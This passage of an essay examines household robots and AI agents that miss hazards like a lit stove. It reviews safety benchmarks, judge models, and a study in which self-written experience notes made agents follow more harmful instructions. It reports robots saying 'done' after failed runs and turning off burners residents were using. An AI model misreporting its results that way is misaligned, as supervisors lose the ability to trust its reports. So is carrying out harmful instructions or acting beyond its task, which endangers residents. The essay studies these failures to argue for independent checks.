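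Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried a separate judge that passed warnings to the model doing the task. This raised the average share of hazards dealt with for eight of nine models. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it rose from 19.7 to 32.5 percent. But that model's rate for the lit stove fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent, and two other models also got worse at the stove. Adding a judge can therefore make a robot worse at dealing with a hazard it already handled fairly well.

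Inspection is harder when the inspector has to find the hazards itself. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had models walk around simulated rooms and report dangers such as paper beside a lit stove or a knife within a child's reach. Each of the 1,000 tasks contained one to five hazards, and the model had 20 steps to find them. The best model, Seed 2.0 Pro, had an F1 of 34.7 percent, while a person who did 50 of the tasks scored 98.0 percent.

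The models mostly failed by overlooking hazards. GPT-5.5 found 31.2 percent of all the hazards but only 9.0 percent of the fire hazards. It also explored little, and 58 percent of its actions were turns on the spot. When Yao and colleagues prevented it from walking, its score fell by only 2.4 points.

Checking for a particular danger may be much easier than an open-ended search. In the SafetyALFRED kitchens, eight of the eleven models noticed a lit stove in over 90 percent of images when asked whether there was a hazard in view. That test isn't directly comparable to searching a house, since the models didn't have to find the stove first. But a robot that knows which burner it used can go straight there and look, so it should do better than one that searches for anything dangerous.

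Using two different models would help only if they missed different hazards. GPT-5.5 found 31.2 percent of the hazards, and Seed 2.0 Pro found 29.9 percent. If their misses were independent, the pair would find 1 − (0.688 × 0.701), or about 52 percent. If GPT-5.5 found everything Seed 2.0 Pro did, the pair would find only 31 percent. The models had similar weaknesses, especially with falling objects and dangers to children, so the pair would probably find less than 52 percent. Even 52 percent would leave nearly half of the hazards unreported. A sensor on the stove is a more independent check because it doesn't share the models' weaknesses.

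### What practice teaches

Players of the spaceship game already knew the last step, and practice helped them, presumably by strengthening the link between that step and the one before it. Training can do more for a robot, because it can add a step the robot never had.

Yao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on examples of home inspections. Its F1 rose from 18.7 to 45.3 percent, higher than any larger model they tested, and the share of fire hazards it found rose from 1.7 to 51.0 percent. The test used different rooms and objects from the training, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers.

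But experience from ordinary tasks can also make agents less safe. Some agents write notes after each task and look up the most relevant ones before starting another. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up notes from harmless household tasks, then gave them harmful instructions. Every model carried out a larger share of these instructions than before, with the share rising from 21.2 to 29.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 30.1 to 39.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

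The notes themselves seem to be responsible. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to their starting levels, at 23.4 percent for GPT-4o and 26.8 percent for Claude. The notes explained how to complete tasks but seldom when to hold back. Adding notes about refused tasks reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

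Zhao and colleagues measured obedience to harmful instructions, not whether robots left hazards behind after a task. But the same process could plausibly spread omissions. If a robot makes tea, leaves the burner on and records the job as a success, its notes will contain a recipe that omits turning off the burner, and it may follow that recipe next time. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the burner in the success test before the robot starts learning from its own results.

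### Turning off somebody else's burner

Every remedy that makes a robot more likely to switch things off also makes it more likely to switch off something in use. People made this kind of error in the doughnut experiment, when they cleaned a machine that didn't need it. In the HomeLoop tests, most models turned off the stove while the resident was cooking.

Some evidence is less worrying: the models in Torres-Fonseca and colleagues' study often reported hazards in safe kitchens, but when they had a task to do, they generally didn't act on the objects they had flagged. They seem to have ignored false alarms much as they ignored real hazards, so a prompt that makes them act on real hazards could make them act on false alarms too, as the timed reminders did in the simulated week.

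A record of who switched the burner on would prevent many of these errors. The robot could turn off a burner it had lit for its own task and leave the others alone unless there was an immediate danger. The record wouldn't settle every case. If a resident had put a pan of soup on a burner the robot had lit, the robot would do better to ask before turning it off. Cui and colleagues include asking a clarifying question among the correct responses in their safety test, along with going ahead and going ahead with safeguards.

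Asking has drawbacks too. If the robot asks about every burner, people will start answering without looking, and if it asks when nobody is home, the burner stays lit. Turning the burner off automatically after a period without an answer would cover that case, though it would occasionally ruin a stew.

### What "done" tells a supervisor

A robot's "done" message can be a false completion signal to the person who receives it. Someone making their own tea may notice that the flame is still on, but someone in the next room who hears that the tea is ready may have no reason to check the stove. The dispatcher before the Cayce collision was in a similar position.

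A planner's "done" message may contain very little information. Bai and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that out of every 100 runs, the model reported "done" for all of the roughly 70 that succeeded and about 25 of the 30 that failed. Hearing "done" should therefore raise a supervisor's estimate of the chance that a run succeeded from about 70 percent to only 74 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimate rises from about 72 to 78 percent.

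Every run without the message had failed, so its absence was more informative than its presence. But a supervisor who hears "done" after nearly every job, and usually finds the job done, will probably stop checking. This prediction is based on how pilots and train crews behave, since none of these studies measured how people respond to such messages.

A more useful message would report the state of the kitchen and the source of that information, such as "Tea poured. Left burner still on, according to the stove." The person could then turn off the burner even if the robot's plan never included that step. A program should fill in the second sentence directly from the sensor, because a language model may write a likely reading instead of the actual one.
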